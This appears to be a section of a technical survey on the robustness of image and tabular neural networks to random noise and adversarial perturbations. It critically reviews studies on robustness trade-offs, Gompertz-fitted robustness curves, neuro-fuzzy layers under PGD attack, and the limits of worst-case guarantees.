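Adversarial training helped against both random noise and attacks, while training on random noise gave no protection against attacks. In the PRBench paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore say robustness to noise comes "for free" with adversarial training, and suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods. But under light noise, the adversarially trained network misclassifies about nine more images in every hundred than the ordinary one, and it does better only when the noise is strong.

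Robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a simple task in which one pixel is a reliable clue to the answer and many others are weak clues. Small changes to every pixel can overwhelm the weak clues, so a model that resists such changes has to rely on the reliable pixel. Shifting the image by up to three pixels each way can move that pixel to any of 49 positions. A model that resists shifts has to ignore those positions and use the weak clues, so no model can fully resist both kinds of change.

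The trade-off also appears outside this artificial task. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against elastic deformation, which bends an image as if it were printed on rubber, carried over poorly to other changes and sometimes made a network more vulnerable to them. In a milder case, Zimmerli and colleagues retrained a network on images covered by geometric masks, and it then coped with masks of new shapes but not new colours.

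Another experiment provides weak evidence that the two kinds of failure have separate causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports tests on image networks in which one layer was made progressively narrower, limiting how much information could pass through. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while accuracy under attack was low throughout. The paper concludes that lack of capacity does not explain vulnerability to attacks. However, accuracy under attack was already very low, so it had little room to fall. Accuracy on clean images also fell, which would lower accuracy on corrupted images even if the networks had become no more sensitive to corruption.

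### Robustness curves

All of these results depend on how strong the disturbance is, so a single figure can mislead. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, instead plot the error for every noise level $\sigma$ from 0 to 1, measured in standard deviations of each input. At each level they add noise many times, compute the mean squared error over the whole data set each time, and take the value that 95% of the runs stay below:

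$$\theta(\sigma) = \min\{\theta : P(\mathrm{MSE}_\sigma \le \theta) \ge 0.95\}.$$

The robustness curve shows $\theta(\sigma)$ divided by the error without noise, so a height of 2 means the error has doubled. The method needs no access to the model's weights. However, the 95% refers to repeated tests of the whole data set, not to the share of individual predictions with an error below $\theta$. A few very large errors can also disappear in the average.

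Levene and Harris tested networks on five data sets and fitted each curve with an S-shaped formula, the Gompertz function:

$$g(\sigma) = d + (a - d)\exp\!\big(-e^{-b(\sigma - c)}\big).$$

The parameters $d$ and $a$ set the bottom and top of the curve, $b$ sets how steeply it rises, and $c$ marks where it rises fastest. To rank the data sets, every curve was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which removes $a$ and $d$, and the curves were compared by how much of the range each spent below the others. The table shows this ranking beside the noise level at which the error doubles.

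| Data set | Rank by rescaled curve | Noise level at which the error doubles |
|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 1 | 0.055 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 2 | 0.073 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 3 | 0.303 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 4 | Above 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 0.153 |

The top-ranked network is the first to double its error, and the heart disease network never does so in the range tested. Rescaling hides this because it treats a rise to 242 times the original error, the fitted maximum for cancer deaths, like a rise to 2.2 times for heart disease. Comparing when errors double is also biased, because a small starting error doubles sooner. The first two networks had an advantage in starting error because Levene and Harris tested them on the data used to train them. The original curves would be more useful for comparing several models on one data set, where the inputs and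 the unit of error are the same.

### Fuzzy components under attack

Some image networks use fuzzy rules to make their decisions easier to interpret. These rules might also help the networks resist small input changes, because they replace sharp cut-offs with graded membership. Shankar, Dogga and Cohen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures*, tested this by replacing the last layer of each of three networks with an adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system (ANFIS), a set of 20 fuzzy rules that the network learns along with its other weights.

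They attacked both versions with projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in small steps. The attack could change each colour value by at most 0.2 for digits and clothing, or 8/255 for the CIFAR images. The table gives the accuracy under this attack, first for the ordinary network and then for the neuro-fuzzy one.

| Network | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
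| ConvNet | 98.4% → 98.0% | 21.4% → 25.9% | 20.6% → 19.4% | 6.9% → 6.1% |
| VGG | 98.7% → 98.6% | 17.6% → 16.0% | 20.0% → 19.9% | 5.3% → 6.1% |
| ResNet18 | 88.0% → 90.8% | 15.7% → 19.4% | 26.6% → 26.7% | 7.9% → 7.0% |

Accuracy rose in five of the twelve comparisons and fell in seven. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy rules help ResNet18 and tend to harm VGG. But ResNet18's clear gains were on the two easier data sets, and ConvNet gained even more on the clothing data set.

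The attack was also probably too weak to settle the question. Each step was 1/35 of the permitted change, so an attack that starts from the original image needs 35 steps to reach the limit. The ordinary ResNet18 kept 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas PRBench's ordinary ResNet-18 fell to 0.0% under several attacks with a similar limit. A second attack, which changes random squares of the image without using the gradient, sometimes did more damage than the first, although an attack that follows the gradient should normally do better than random search.

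Shankar and colleagues also fed every network definite images, so their results do not show how the neuro-fuzzy versions handle an input known only as a range or a fuzzy number.

### What each test can miss

An attack that fails may have been too weak. One network in PRBench, trained to do well on the worst share of random disturbances, had 41.8% accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack but 0.0% under stronger ones. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which studied models that compare satellite images from different dates, says that two attacks with the same size limit can represent very different risks. The result also depends on which images the attacker can alter and which output the attack targets. The study's optimised attacks found failures that simple disturbances missed, but the paper warns that this doesn't establish how the models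 perform under natural damage.

Noise tests can miss rare failures, and averaging over many inputs can hide the minority of inputs that are vulnerable. With noise of up to 0.03, PRBench's ordinary network kept 97.64% of its correct answers on average, but only 89.82% of the images stayed correct at least 99% of the time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise between average and worst-case measures that requires the right answer for all but a small share of the possible changes. The tester has to decide how large that share can be.

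Bounds cover every input in the set but don't show how likely a bad output is. Comparing noise tests with attacks can expose errors in either. Ford and colleagues examined several adversarial defences that later turned out to work only by disrupting the attacker's gradient. None of them improved accuracy on noisy inputs, so a quick noise test would have given reason to doubt them much earlier.

### Is a worst-case guarantee enough?

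If a tester proves a worst-case guarantee that no input in a set causes a failure, the failure rate is zero for every distribution over that set, so sampling and the other tests are unnecessary. This is the case for the two-sensor alarm with a threshold of 2.5.

But the guarantee has to cover the inputs that occur in use. With the threshold at 1.5, a tester can prove that the alarm stays silent when both readings are less than 0.75 from 2. If the readings are independent and uniform between 1 and 3, this covers only 56% of cases. In the other 44%, the alarm sometimes sounds, and the operator still needs to know how often. For images, a limit on each pixel normally excludes a rotation or thick fog, and no limit of this kind describes a vague sentence.

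Proofs are also often unavailable. In the verification experiment with CIFAR-10 networks, one network had no proof for about a quarter of the images, although it classified them correctly. For these images, a failure rate is more informative than a missing proof. A guarantee that the answer never changes can also be the wrong goal, as with a blood pressure of "about 140".

The choice also depends on where the inputs come from. Noise from a camera sensor is not chosen to do the most harm, so the camera's owner might reasonably prefer PRBench's ordinary network, which makes fewer mistakes in light noise. If someone can alter the images on purpose, that network offers no protection despite its high noise score, because AutoAttack made it fail on every image.
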